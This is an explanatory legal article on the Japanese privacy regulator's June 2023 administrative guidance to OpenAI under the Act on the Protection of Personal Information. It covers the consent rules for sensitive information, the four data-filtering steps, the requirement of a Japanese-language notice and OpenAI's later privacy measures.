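# Japan's June 2023 privacy warning to OpenAI

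## Why the regulator acted and what powers it had

On 1 June 2023 Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, warned OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, not to acquire sensitive personal information without people's consent. It also told OpenAI to state in Japanese what it uses personal information for. The next day the commission published a summary of the warning in *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023), which also cautioned businesses, public bodies and ordinary users in Japan about generative AI, software that produces text or images on request.

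### The commission and the law it enforces

The commission enforces the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), Japan's general privacy law, which dates from 2003. The prime minister appoints its chairperson and eight commissioners, four of them part-time, with the consent of both houses of the Diet, the national parliament. The commission is under the prime minister's jurisdiction, but its members exercise their powers independently, and the prime minister can dismiss them only on narrow grounds such as bankruptcy, a prison sentence or misconduct.

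Article 131 of the APPI also requires the commission to protect individuals' rights while giving due weight to the usefulness of personal information, including for new industries. The commission repeated that balance in its June release, mentioning both privacy and the possible benefits of generative AI for innovation, productivity, education and tackling climate change.

The *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003) defines personal information broadly. In the government's English translation, on Japanese Law Translation, the term means information about a living individual that can identify that person by name, date of birth or easy comparison with other information. It also covers certain identifying codes, such as those that represent a bodily feature as data. The definition does not require the information to be secret, so it includes a named person's public blog post.

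Sensitive personal information is a narrower category. It covers a person's race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and experience of being the victim of a crime, along with further items that the cabinet can add by order. What unites them is the risk of unjust discrimination or prejudice. (The Japanese term translates more literally as "special care-required personal information".)

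Two duties mattered for OpenAI:

- Under Article 20(2), a business must not acquire sensitive personal information without the person's prior consent, unless one of a list of exceptions applies.
- Under Article 21(1), a business that acquires any personal information must promptly tell the person its purpose of use, meaning what it will do with the information, or publish that purpose, unless it has already done so.

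The APPI requires consent to collect personal information only when the information is sensitive. A company that collects names and job titles from websites does not need consent, but it must specify its purpose, disclose it and keep to it, and it must not collect the information by deception or other wrongful means. This partly explains why the warning concentrated on sensitive information, even though OpenAI's system was trained on enormous quantities of text.

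In *個人情報等の取扱いに関係する政策の企画立案・実施の考え方について* (2025), a later paper on policy design, the Personal Information Protection Commission's secretariat described the private-sector privacy rules as relying mainly on self-discipline between the parties. The business governs itself, and the individual monitors it through notices, consent and requests for disclosure or correction. This arrangement suits model training less well than it suits a shop and its customers, because someone whose words a developer collects from a website may never deal with the developer.

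### From guidance to orders

In 2023 the commission could take measures of varying strength. It had to establish more to use the stronger ones, and a company could face criminal penalties only for refusing to comply with the strongest.

| Measure | What the commission needed | If the company ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance or advice (Article 147) | A need to implement the APPI's rules for businesses; no finding of a violation | No penalty |
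| Recommendation (Article 148(1)) | A violation of a listed duty and a need to protect individuals' rights and interests | No direct penalty, but a possible order |
| Order (Article 148(2)) | Failure to follow a recommendation without legitimate grounds, and an impending serious infringement of individuals' rights and interests | Possible public announcement; up to one year's imprisonment or a ¥1 million fine for the offender, and up to ¥100 million for the company |
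| Urgent order (Article 148(3)) | A violation of a duty on a shorter list, serious prejudice to individuals' rights and interests, and a need for urgent measures | The same consequences as for an ordinary order |

Breaking the consent rule did not therefore lead straight to a fine. PwC Legal make the general point in an overview of the law: outside exceptional cases such as misappropriation, criminal penalties follow only when a business violates an order. Even then the maximum for a company, ¥100 million, came to roughly $700,000 at the exchange rate of the time. (The amendment bill of April 2026 touches both orders and surcharges, as the law firm Miyake & Partners (2026) note.)

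The commission's enforcement options differed for the two duties in the warning. Article 20 is on the lists of violations for both recommendations and urgent orders, so the commission could in principle have issued an urgent order over sensitive information, without first making a recommendation, if it had found a violation and serious harm. Article 21 is only on the list for recommendations. If OpenAI had failed to publish its purpose of use, the commission would have had to recommend a correction first and could have issued an order only after OpenAI disregarded it.

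Article 146 also let the commission demand documents and inspect premises. A business that refused or gave false answers risked a fine of up to ¥500,000. The commission mentioned no such demand or inspection in its published summary of the OpenAI warning.

### Reaching a company abroad

The APPI applied to OpenAI even though the company is based in the United States. Article 171 extends the law to businesses that handle the personal information of people in Japan from abroad, if they do so in connection with supplying goods or services to people in Japan. OpenAI met this condition because ChatGPT had users there. The commission did not cite Article 171 in its summary, but it addressed the warning to two American entities, OpenAI, L.L.C. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The warning covered the information of both users and non-users of ChatGPT.

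The APPI is harder to enforce abroad than to apply there. The commission must formally serve a recommendation, an order or a demand for documents on the recipient. If it asks a foreign authority to deliver the papers and receives no certificate of delivery within six months, it can post a notice on its own notice board, which takes effect six weeks later, so this route takes more than seven months. Guidance under Article 147 is not on the list of measures that need formal service, so the commission could send it without these steps. The commission did not give this as a reason for choosing guidance, and whether it influenced the choice is a guess.

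### What kind of act the warning was

The warning was administrative guidance, a non-binding instruction from a regulator. The commission named Article 147 as its legal basis, and The Japan Times reported the commission's statement that it had not confirmed any specific violation of the law. As Article 148 is written, recommendations and orders both require a violation, so guidance was the strongest measure the commission could take at that point.

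Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PPC order in the investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT compliance* (2023), an entry in an online policy tracker, calls the commission's measure an order in its title and a warning in its description, which also mentions a preceding investigation. The title is wrong, and the commission's release does not describe an investigation. The commission called the measure *chūi kanki*, a "call for attention", and used the same term for its general notice to the Japanese public. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), written by lawyers in Tokyo within a week of the measure, correctly classified it as administrative guidance.

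The commission wrote that the warning reflected the concerns it had clearly identified so far, and that it might take additional action if it found new ones. In *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*, an article for the news service MLex, Sakamaki (2023) called the guidance "only a slap on the hand", which is a fair description of its legal consequences.

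### Spring 2023

The warning came two months after Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, took a much harsher measure. On 30 March it ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT in Italy and opened an investigation into possible breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The Japanese government followed the case closely. The Cabinet Office's slides on foreign regulators, *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応*, trace the dispute almost meeting by meeting.

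OpenAI met the Garante on 5 and 11 April, and on 12 April the Garante published its demands. OpenAI had to explain its data processing publicly, base its use of users' data for training on either consent or legitimate interests, and give people who did not use ChatGPT a way to object. It also had to introduce age checks and run a publicity campaign. The Garante lifted the suspension on 28 April, after OpenAI had published a notice and created a form that let people in Europe opt out of having their data used for training. OpenAI said it could not correct false statements about people but would let them request deletion. It had yet to introduce an age verification system or run the publicity campaign, and the investigation continued.

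The Garante had broader legal powers than the Japanese commission. Its vice-president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, later told an audience in Tokyo that one concern had been whether OpenAI had a lawful ground for processing personal data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023). The GDPR requires such a ground for all personal data, so the Garante could question the whole training process. The Japanese commission could not raise the same objection to the use of ordinary personal information under the APPI.

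Other regulators were also looking into OpenAI. Canada's privacy commissioner announced an inquiry on 4 April and opened a joint investigation with provincial authorities in May. Spain's regulator announced an investigation on 13 April. The same day, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The Cabinet Office also noted press reports that France and Germany had opened inquiries and that South Korea's regulator had contacted OpenAI to check for violations.

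Meanwhile, the Japanese government was courting OpenAI. On 10 April the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on his first international trip since ChatGPT's launch. They discussed the technology's merits and its privacy and copyright risks, and Altman said afterwards that he was considering opening an office in Japan. The chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, said the government would consider adopting tools like ChatGPT if it could resolve concerns about privacy and cybersecurity, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023).

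Two weeks later, on 24 April, officials from across the government held the first meeting of an AI Strategy Team. Its agenda covered precautions for using ChatGPT, possible uses in ministries and preparations for the G7, which Japan was chairing that year. An official from the commission's secretariat attended, according to the minutes in the Cabinet Office's *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023).

The G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, issued a communiqué on 20 May that called for international discussion of AI governance and recognised an immediate need to take stock of generative AI's opportunities and challenges. The commission quoted both passages in its June release. The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts advising the Japanese government, completed its own review on 26 May, six days before the warning. In the short version, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）*, the council compared generative AI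 to the internal combustion engine and urged a bold strategy so that Japan would not fall behind. It also wanted the government to address the risks, partly so that the public would feel secure.

The commission was also preparing for its own G7 event, a meeting of the G7 countries' privacy regulators that its chairperson, Mieko Tanno, chaired on 20 and 21 June (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, *G7 DPAs' Communiqué*, 2023). In their *Statement on Generative AI* (2023), the regulators declared that existing law applied to generative AI. They listed the legal authority for using personal information in training data among their concerns, and told developers to build privacy into their products from the design stage. They explicitly mentioned Italy's suspension. They also included "issuing a regulatory notice" among the actions under way in G7 countries, which probably refers to the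 warning to OpenAI, though they did not say whose notice they meant.

### Why the commission moved in June

The commission attributed its release to the spread of generative AI services in Japan and to the international debate. It did not explain why it singled out OpenAI at that time, and Japanese privacy lawyers disagreed about the reason.

Daisuke Tatsuno, a partner at Baker McKenzie in Tokyo, told a seminar on 7 June that he was surprised to see the commission act, and publish its action, while the EU was still debating its AI Act. He thought this showed a determination to regulate generative AI more strictly than before, and that the government had become less lenient to align with the G7 summit's call for responsible AI.

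Yoichiro Itakura, a partner at Hikari Sogo Law Offices, was more suspicious, telling Sakamaki that "something looks odd." He suggested that the commission may have been under pressure to act against OpenAI because ChatGPT had become popular in Japan and the commission was about to host the other G7 regulators. He also doubted that the warning would help companies much, since the commission had left similar questions about sensitive information in search engines unresolved for years.

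Tatsuno's comparison with the EU is weaker than it looks because the commission was applying an existing privacy law, as Italy had done with the GDPR two months earlier. Sakamaki also found no sign of plans for AI legislation in Japan at the time. Still, a regulator can watch an industry more closely without a new law, and the commission said it would keep monitoring generative AI.

The timing supports Itakura's suggestion that the commission may have yielded to pressure. The warning came less than three weeks before the regulators' meeting, and the experts Sakamaki interviewed agreed at least that the commission probably wanted to show beforehand that Japan was not ignoring privacy problems in AI. But the commission could have wanted to make a good impression as host without yielding to pressure. The mildness of the measure does not settle the matter either, because a commission would have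 chosen guidance whether it wanted a quick public gesture or had serious concerns but had not yet found a violation.

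## What the warning told OpenAI to do

The Personal Information Protection Commission's published summary of the warning is little more than a page long, and nearly all of it concerns sensitive personal information. The commission first told OpenAI not to acquire such information about anyone, whether or not they use ChatGPT, without prior consent, unless an exception in Article 20(2) of the APPI applies. It then gave more detailed instructions for the material that OpenAI collects to train its models and for the prompts that users type. The final sentence covers purposes of use.

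### When the law does not require consent

Under Article 20(2), in the government's version on Japanese Law Translation, a business may acquire sensitive information without consent if:

- a law or regulation provides for it;
- someone's life, wellbeing or property needs protection, and consent is difficult to obtain;
- there is a special need to improve public health or promote children's healthy development, and consent is difficult to obtain;
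- the business has to cooperate with a public body's legal functions, and asking for consent would probably interfere with them;
- the business is an academic research institution and needs the information for research;
- the business gets the information from such an institution for joint research;
- the person concerned, or a publisher of a listed kind, has made the information public;
- the cabinet has added a comparable case by order.

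The two research exceptions do not apply if the use risks unjustly infringing individuals' rights. The cabinet has added two more exceptions. One covers conditions that are obvious from a person's appearance, such as a disability that a shop's security camera records. The other covers data that a business receives through outsourcing, a merger or a joint-use arrangement.

For a company that trains models on web pages, the most important exception is the one for published information, which applies only to information published by certain people and bodies. The Personal Information Protection Commission's guidelines on the APPI list the person concerned, national and local government, academic institutions, the press (including individuals who report for a living), professional writers, religious bodies and political bodies, as well as foreign governments, international organisations and the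 foreign counterparts of the private bodies. The list does not include ordinary internet users who write about somebody else, so a business may need consent to copy sensitive information even when anyone can read it.

### Four steps for training data

The commission told OpenAI to do four things when it collects information for machine learning:

1. Take the necessary measures to keep sensitive information out of what it collects.
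2. As soon as possible after collection, reduce as far as it can any sensitive information that may have slipped in.
3. If it still discovers sensitive information, delete it or make the person unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before turning the material into a training dataset.
4. If the person concerned, the commission or a similar body asks it not to collect sensitive information from a particular site or third party, comply unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

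These steps are less strict than the ban above them. The commission asked OpenAI to try to keep sensitive information out and reduce what remained, but it didn't set an error rate or specify a filtering method. OpenAI had to delete or de-identify only what it discovered. It could follow every step and still train a model on a medical history that its filters had missed, although the general ban makes no exception for honest mistakes.

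Unlike Article 20(2), the instruction on requests gave people a way to object to a source before OpenAI collects from it. But a person has to know that the source exists and that OpenAI might use it. The commission did not say what would count as a legitimate reason for refusing a request, or require OpenAI to delete what it had already taken from the source.

Letting people withdraw information from training could help disinformation spread, make AI systems less accurate and raise the rate of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), as Masahiro Kurita of Nagoya University notes in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, an article in the communications ministry's policy journal. That argument applies less to the commission's instruction, which concerned only sensitive information. A model hardly needs a private individual's diagnosis to answer questions about medicine. The argument is stronger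 for politicians, whose health or criminal record may be of public interest, and OpenAI could perhaps have given that as its reason for refusing.

### One diagnosis on three websites

Suppose a schoolteacher named Keiko Sato has epilepsy. She writes about it on her blog, a newspaper mentions it in a profile of her, and a stranger posts her name and diagnosis on a forum.

OpenAI does not need consent to take the diagnosis from the blog, because Sato published it herself, or from the newspaper, because the press is on the list. It does need her consent to take the diagnosis from the forum post, unless the post's author is a professional writer or belongs to another listed group.

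OpenAI might argue that it may take the fact of Sato's epilepsy from any source, because the statute exempts sensitive information that the person has made public and Sato has made her epilepsy public. The Personal Information Protection Commission's guidelines weigh against this argument. Their example of a violation is a business that finds someone's creed or criminal record in material posted online by a publisher the statute doesn't list, then adds it to a database entry on that person. The violation depends on who posted the material, but the commission did not consider a fact that the person had also disclosed. If the stranger mentions a second illness that Sato has never made public, OpenAI's argument fails for that illness.

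In the forum example, OpenAI could take the first step by leaving out forums where people often discuss other people's health. If it collected this forum anyway, it would have to search the new material promptly for passages that connect a name with a diagnosis, and remove as many as it could. If OpenAI later found the post about Sato, it would have to delete the post or make her unidentifiable before building the training dataset. Removing her name might not be enough, because describing her as the only science teacher at a named village school would still identify her. Sato could also ask OpenAI not to collect sensitive information from the forum.

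It is less clear whether OpenAI would also have to filter out the blog and the newspaper profile. The commission attached the legal exceptions to its general ban and did not repeat them in the four steps. But it introduced the steps as details of the ban, so the exceptions probably apply to them too, which would let OpenAI keep both the blog and the profile.

In practice, a developer may be unable to tell the three copies apart. Miyake & Partners point out that large web collections inevitably include accounts of illness, religious belief and criminal records, and that it is hard to determine whether the person concerned or another permitted publisher made them public. Someone else might have written a blog in Sato's name. A cautious developer would discard all three copies, including two that the law allows it to keep.

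The commission told OpenAI to clean up its data before training, when it can still delete a document in the ordinary way. It gave no instruction for the case in which OpenAI discovers the forum post only after training a model on it. Privacy experts interviewed by Sakamaki in June 2023 wondered whether OpenAI could find and delete one person's sensitive information at that stage. Their doubt was reasonable, since Miyake & Partners describe removing particular data from a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, as technically difficult. But it isn't a valid objection to the warning, which didn't require OpenAI to do this. Because the four steps applied only before training, they offered nothing to people whose information had already gone into the models behind ChatGPT.

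### Collecting and acquiring

The commission forbade OpenAI to *acquire* sensitive information without consent, but its four steps referred to *collecting* information. Itakura, the lawyer who suspected the commission had acted under pressure, told Sakamaki that it had in effect let OpenAI collect data while forbidding it to acquire sensitive data. "This seems lenient, in terms of the existing PPC rules," he said, using the commission's English initials.

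The guidelines support him. In them, the Personal Information Protection Commission explains that a business does not acquire personal information if it only views it on a public web page and doesn't copy it. A crawler, the program that gathers web pages for a training dataset, does copy them. On the natural reading, OpenAI would acquire Sato's diagnosis as soon as its crawler saved the forum post, and deleting the post an hour later would not undo the violation.

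The law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2025) reads the warning differently. It says the commission explained that a developer that takes the prescribed measures does not "acquire" the sensitive information it collects, and so does not need consent. This reading fits the four steps better, since a regulator that thought collection had already broken the law would have little reason to set a later deadline for deletion. However, the commission did not say this in its published summary, and it did not say when collection becomes acquisition. The most likely point is the creation of the training dataset, because OpenAI had to finish deleting the information by then.

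Miyake & Partners write more bluntly that the commission presented the warning as an application of Article 20(2), but that in practice it was somewhat extralegal. They add that the warning left unclear whether the acquisition itself was legal.

Itakura was right that the commission was lenient by its own standards. The leniency had a practical justification, because applying the guidelines strictly would have made it very hard to train on web data. A developer would have to judge whether each item was sensitive, identify the person and obtain consent, and Kurita warns that this could make the cost prohibitive. He also reports the concern that constant, detailed requests would turn consent into an empty formality. The commission's compromise was workable, but it stretched the meaning of "acquire". The statistics exception of 2026 later addressed the same problem through legislation.

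Hiroshi Miyashita, a law professor at Chuo University, acknowledged that sensitive information was perhaps an easy target for a caution under the APPI. But he told Sakamaki that if the commission pursued stronger enforcement on this basis, it might over-regulate the use of sensitive data from websites in general, including Google's search engine and sites that aggregate social media posts.

The warning itself did not have that effect, because it was non-binding and addressed only to OpenAI. His concern is more serious as a prediction, because Article 20(2) applies to every business. A search engine keeps copies of web pages so that users can find them, often by searching for a person's name. It could not de-identify Sato's forum post and still return it to someone who searched for her name. If the commission issued binding orders on the same theory, it would have to exempt search engines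 or explain why they were different, which would settle the questions Itakura complained it had left open.

Miyashita would have preferred the commission to start from basic values. He contrasted its approach with that of the Italian regulator, which had objected to the use of personal data to improve algorithms. He argued that using people as tools for machines conflicts with the respect for human dignity behind the GDPR. The APPI, with its narrower consent rule, gave the commission little basis for a similar objection.

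### Prompts and outputs

The commission told OpenAI that, without a legitimate reason, it must not handle sensitive information in prompts from users who had opted out of training. "Handle" is a broad word, since ChatGPT has to process a diagnosis even to tell one of these users what to eat with diabetes. The commission presumably regarded answering the question as a legitimate reason, although it gave no examples. Training on the prompt would plainly conflict with the user's choice.

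OpenAI can easily satisfy the consent rule when people type information about themselves, because the Personal Information Protection Commission's guidelines treat a person who properly supplies sensitive information directly to a business as consenting to the business acquiring it. But if a man asks ChatGPT about his mother's dementia and gives her name, she has not consented in this way, because she supplied nothing. The general ban covers her, as it includes people who do not use ChatGPT, but the commission did not explain how OpenAI should recognise such a prompt or what it should do with one.

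Ryoji Mori, a privacy lawyer at Eichi Law Offices, told Sakamaki that he did not understand why the commission had limited its guidance to machine learning and left out the data in prompts and outputs. He was partly wrong about prompts, because the general ban and the instruction on users who opt out both apply to them. But the commission gave no specific instruction about the prompts of users who had not opted out.

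The commission did not tell OpenAI what to do if ChatGPT revealed someone's illness or invented a criminal conviction for them. Article 22 of the APPI requires businesses to try to keep personal data accurate, but the commission did not invoke it. The article only requires an effort, and it covers personal information in a searchable database, so it is hard to apply to sentences that a model composes on request. The Italian regulator had already raised with OpenAI that spring the problem of false statements about people.

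### A notice in Japanese

The last instruction applied to all personal information, sensitive or not. OpenAI had to notify people of its purposes of use or publish them, in Japanese, for both users and non-users.

Article 21(1) requires companies to notify people or publish a notice, but it doesn't specify a language. The Personal Information Protection Commission added the requirement to use Japanese because an English privacy policy would tell many people in Japan little about what OpenAI does with their information. Non-users need the notice most, since they have no account through which OpenAI could notify them. The commission's guidelines apply the duty even to information that people have voluntarily put on the internet. OpenAI could therefore take Sato's diagnosis from her blog without her consent, but it would still have to publish what it planned to do with it.

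This instruction was the easiest to carry out and for outsiders to check. OpenAI only had to write and post a page, whereas nobody outside the company could see how well it filtered its training data.

The commission did not discuss a stricter duty in Article 21(2). A business that obtains personal information directly from someone in writing must tell that person its purpose beforehand, and the guidelines extend this to information typed into an online form. They exempt business cards because people hand those over voluntarily and in a format they choose. The company provides the chat window, as it would a form, but the user decides what to write, as on a business card, so it is unclear whether the duty covers prompts.

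English-speaking readers could easily have missed some of these instructions. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's summary described the filtering and deletion of training data but left out the requirement to use Japanese, the requests about particular sources and the instruction on opted-out prompts.

### The alert to everyone else

In its general advice of 2 June, the commission covered some of the risks it had not raised with OpenAI, but it asked users of the services to manage them.

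The Personal Information Protection Commission told ordinary users that an AI service might train on personal information they entered and later reproduce it, accurately or not, combined with other information. It explained that these services generate text from statistical correlations, so a fluent answer may contain false personal information. It advised users to read the provider's terms and privacy policy and decide for themselves what to enter.

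The commission gave businesses two rules. Before putting personal information into a prompt, they should make sure that this is necessary for the purpose of use they have specified. They should also check that the AI provider will not use personal data for machine learning. In the APPI, personal data means personal information from a searchable database, such as a customer list. The commission gave the second rule because a business that enters such data without the person's consent may break the law if the provider uses it for anything except producing the response.

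A hotel might paste a guest's complaint and booking record into a chatbot to draft a reply. If answering complaints is among the hotel's stated purposes, this meets the first rule. But if the chatbot's provider also trains on the prompt, the hotel may have broken the law, even though it gained nothing from the training.

Public bodies received similar advice but with a stricter limit. They should enter only the minimum personal information their purpose requires, and they too had to check that the provider would not train on that information.

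The commission did not explain the legal reasoning behind the training rule, and lawyers disagree about what it implies. The main difficulty is Article 27, which generally forbids a business to provide personal data to a third party without consent. Koiwa (2025), a student at Chuo University, collected the competing views in *生成AIへの個人情報の入力と個人情報保護法の「第三者提供」規制における法的課題*. Some lawyers infer that if the provider uses the data only to answer the prompt, the business has not "provided" it to anyone. This would resemble the commission's treatment of cloud storage, where a customer does not provide data to a storage company that is contractually barred from handling it and has suitable access controls. Other lawyers reply that an AI company has to analyse a prompt to answer it, and so handles the data even if it does not train on it. This objection is strong because the commission's cloud storage rule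 depends on the provider not handling the data.

OpenAI's location overseas adds a complication that the alert did not mention. Article 28 generally requires a business to obtain consent before providing personal data to a third party abroad, unless the recipient has safeguards equivalent to those in the APPI or its country has a recognised privacy regime. Itakura told Sakamaki that transfers to OpenAI overseas were the main issue in the questions he received about ChatGPT and similar services. He usually advised obtaining people's consent and keeping personal data out of prompts, which is stricter than checking whether the provider trains on prompts.

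## What OpenAI has done in Japan since

OpenAI has made no known public reply to the warning. It may have replied privately, since a company can answer guidance by letter and the commission's published summary set no date for a report. OpenAI was corresponding with other regulators that spring. In a letter dated 15 June 2023, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), referred to OpenAI's 14 April response to its questions about generative AI and asked for more information, starting with any formal assessments of the privacy risks of OpenAI's GPT models.

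The warning came up again in 2026, when the Diet debated amending the APPI. In a July summary of that debate, the law firm Miyake & Partners compares the proposed rules with the warning. The comparison is the firm's own, and the summary mentions no minister or official explaining how OpenAI had responded. The rest of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own documents.

### Testing for an effect

OpenAI could have introduced a privacy measure after June 2023 for many reasons. Italy had already won concessions from the company, and the ICO was asking it questions two weeks after Japan's warning. A measure introduced only in Japan would be better evidence that the warning had an effect, and a document linking a measure to the warning would be better still. No such document is known for any of the warning's instructions.

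| What the commission asked for | OpenAI's closest measure | Earliest known date | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice of purposes of use in Japanese | A Japanese privacy page for business customers | October 2024 | Japanese-speaking customers |
| Less sensitive information in training data | Excluding some websites and masking personal details | August 2025 | Training data in general |
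| Compliance with requests about particular sources | A form for removing personal information from ChatGPT's answers | June 2023 | "Certain jurisdictions", in the current wording |
| Restraint with prompts from users who opted out of training | The training opt-out itself | April 2023, before the warning | All users |

The dates show when OpenAI is known to have had each measure, and some of the measures may be older.

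### The notice in Japanese

OpenAI published a new privacy policy on 23 June 2023, three weeks after the warning. *Privacy policy* (2023) lists the company's purposes for using personal information, including providing and improving its services, research and preventing fraud. It also explains that OpenAI may train models on what users type. Despite the timing, the policy does not seem to be a response to Japan, since it has a section for users in Europe and another on American state laws but does not mention Japan. A policy in English could not satisfy the instruction on its own.

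OpenAI's earliest Japanese-language privacy page with a known date is from 31 October 2024, almost 17 months after the warning. Daiyuu Nobori, of Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, cites it in *OpenAI (ChatGPT) の企業向け約款等で個人情報保護・セキュリティ上気になる点のまとめ* (2024), a paper on OpenAI's terms for business customers. The page concerns those customers' data, so it would be of little use to Keiko Sato, the imaginary teacher whose epilepsy a stranger mentioned on a forum. Nobori translated OpenAI's general privacy policy from English himself, perhaps because OpenAI had no Japanese version or because he preferred the original.

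OpenAI's help article *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* is more relevant to people without an account. As of July 2026, OpenAI said there that it trains on public web pages, material from partners, and information from users and its own trainers. It said it uses this data to develop abilities such as prediction and reasoning, and not to build profiles of people, contact them or target advertising at them. This is a statement of purpose in the APPI's sense, and a Japanese version would provide most of what the commission wanted for non-users.

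However, OpenAI wrote the article with European law in mind. It cites legitimate interests "under privacy laws like the GDPR" as its basis for using personal information and describes safeguards for data that leaves Europe, but does not mention Japan. OpenAI had some form of notice about training data by June 2023, when its privacy policy linked to a help article on the subject.

### Filtering the training data

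OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (August 2025), a two-page overview, describes how the company filters training data. The company first leaves out websites that mainly aggregate personal or sensitive information. It then removes duplicate text, since a model is more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in its training data. Finally, it runs Privacy Filter, a tool built from its own language models, which finds and masks details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses before training.

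This is close to the order of the commission's four steps. But the commission was concerned about facts like an illness or a conviction, while the tool OpenAI describes looks mainly for details that identify or locate someone.

According to the help article, OpenAI may train on public forums, so the post about Sato could well get past the first filter. Privacy Filter might then mask her name but leave the mention of her epilepsy. That would be enough only if nothing else in the post identified her.

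Famous people may get less protection. OpenAI designed the tool to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details, and it wants its models to recognise public figures. Under the APPI, whether consent is needed depends on who published the information, regardless of the person's fame. If a stranger wrote on a forum about the scientist's depression, OpenAI could keep the passage as public biography even though the law would require the scientist's consent.

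It is hard to judge from outside how well the tool works. OpenAI reports "state-of-the-art precision", which normally refers to the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. A filter that correctly flags 500 of 1,000 names and flags nothing else has perfect precision but misses half the names. To judge compliance with the warning, the commission would need to know what share of personal details the filter catches, which OpenAI did not report. In its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which Californian law requires, OpenAI acknowledges that some of its data may include personal information. That alone would not breach the four steps.

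OpenAI described Privacy Filter as part of its general training process, so people in Japan should benefit from it regardless of why the company built it. OpenAI did not mention Japan or say when it began using the filter.

OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about individuals, even when it is available online. The commission had not asked for this, but the training addresses part of the complaint by Mori, the lawyer who criticised the commission for leaving out ChatGPT's outputs.

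### Requests from individuals

Under the warning, Sato could ask OpenAI not to collect sensitive information from the forum. The closest option OpenAI offers is for website owners, who can block its crawler, GPTBot, by using a robots.txt file to list the parts of a site that crawlers should not visit. This would keep GPTBot away from the forum post, but only the forum's owner can do it.

In a help article, OpenAI tells people in "certain jurisdictions" that they can object to its models' processing of their information, through an online portal or by email. The article does not list the jurisdictions, so readers in Japan cannot tell from it whether they are included. OpenAI asks for details such as the person's name, the relevant web addresses and examples of ChatGPT's answers. It then decides case by case, and may weigh privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest.

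OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* presents such a request as a way to stop information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. That is useful, but the commission wanted Sato to be able to stop the collection. With OpenAI's remedy, she would have to discover that ChatGPT was revealing her illness before she could show OpenAI an example.

The removal form also more likely came from OpenAI's dealings with the Italian regulator than from the warning. OpenAI's June 2023 policy offered the form to people when the company could not correct false information about them, and it had promised the regulator much the same thing in April.

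### The training opt-out

The opt-out is the clearest example of a measure that the warning did not cause. OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced that all users could keep new conversations out of training by turning off their chat history. OpenAI would store those conversations for 30 days and review them only when it needed to check for abuse. SlashGear's *How To Delete Your ChatGPT Personal Data And History* dates the announcement to April 2023, and the announcement itself mentioned that an earlier, less convenient opt-out already existed. Users in Japan therefore already had this choice when the commission wrote about it.

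Journalists at the time attributed OpenAI's concessions to Italy's actions. On the day the commission published the warning, a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE, *Japan watchdog warns ChatGPT-maker OpenAI on user data* (2023), linked the opt-out for Europeans to Italy's suspension of ChatGPT.

The commission added a limit on how OpenAI handles sensitive information from people who opt out. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything in response. Nobori points out that opting out only stops OpenAI from training on a conversation, and OpenAI can still use it for other purposes. Checking for abuse is probably a legitimate reason to handle a diagnosis mentioned in a conversation, but using the diagnosis for general product research would be harder to justify.

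### Why Korea has its own terms

OpenAI does not appear to publish privacy terms specific to Japan. Its index of help articles, *Privacy and policies*, lists items on a Korean consent form, the EU's AI Act, American state privacy laws and California's rules on training data, but nothing on Japan.

OpenAI had a privacy policy for South Korea by June 2025. The *Korea privacy policy* (2025) had a section on American state laws but none on Korean law. The *Korea privacy policy* (2026), updated on 1 April, referred Korean users to a separate Korea Addendum.

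A change in Korean law helps explain the revision. Seulgi Son, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, found that OpenAI had appointed a local representative under Korea's revised privacy law. Covered companies must name the representative in their privacy policy, and the Korean regulator checks this through fact-finding investigations. The legal change does not explain why OpenAI had created a separate Korea policy at least nine months earlier.

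Japan's commission had asked only for a notice in Japanese, through guidance that OpenAI could ignore without a penalty. The Korean case suggests that OpenAI writes national terms mainly where a law dictates their contents. If so, the lack of a Japanese addendum is unsurprising. It is also weak evidence that OpenAI disregarded the warning, because the commission never asked for an addendum.

OpenAI's *Supplier DPA*, its data protection contract for suppliers, does list the APPI among the laws it covers, alongside those of Britain, Canada, South Korea and California. But the contract binds the companies that work for OpenAI, and the Japanese public cannot learn from it how OpenAI uses their information.

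### Nobori's reading of the business terms

The commission had advised Japanese businesses in June 2023 to check what an AI provider does with the personal data they enter. Nobori did so in December 2024 for an economy ministry study group on AI contracts, and he revised his paper the following month. He read four documents:

- OpenAI's business terms of 14 November 2023;
- its data processing addendum of 15 February 2024, which governs personal data that OpenAI processes for customers;
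- the Japanese page on business privacy of 31 October 2024;
- its general privacy policy of 4 November 2024.

The general policy does not cover the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. Nobori included the policy because he thought many employees would analyse personal data in the ordinary ChatGPT window.

Nobori concluded that a business might need the consent of every individual whose data it entered. Some companies hoped to avoid needing consent by relying on the commission's rule for cloud storage providers that do not handle the data. But in its business terms, OpenAI expects customers to process personal data with its service and tells them to obtain any necessary consents. Nobori inferred from this that OpenAI handles the data and that the cloud rule therefore does not apply.

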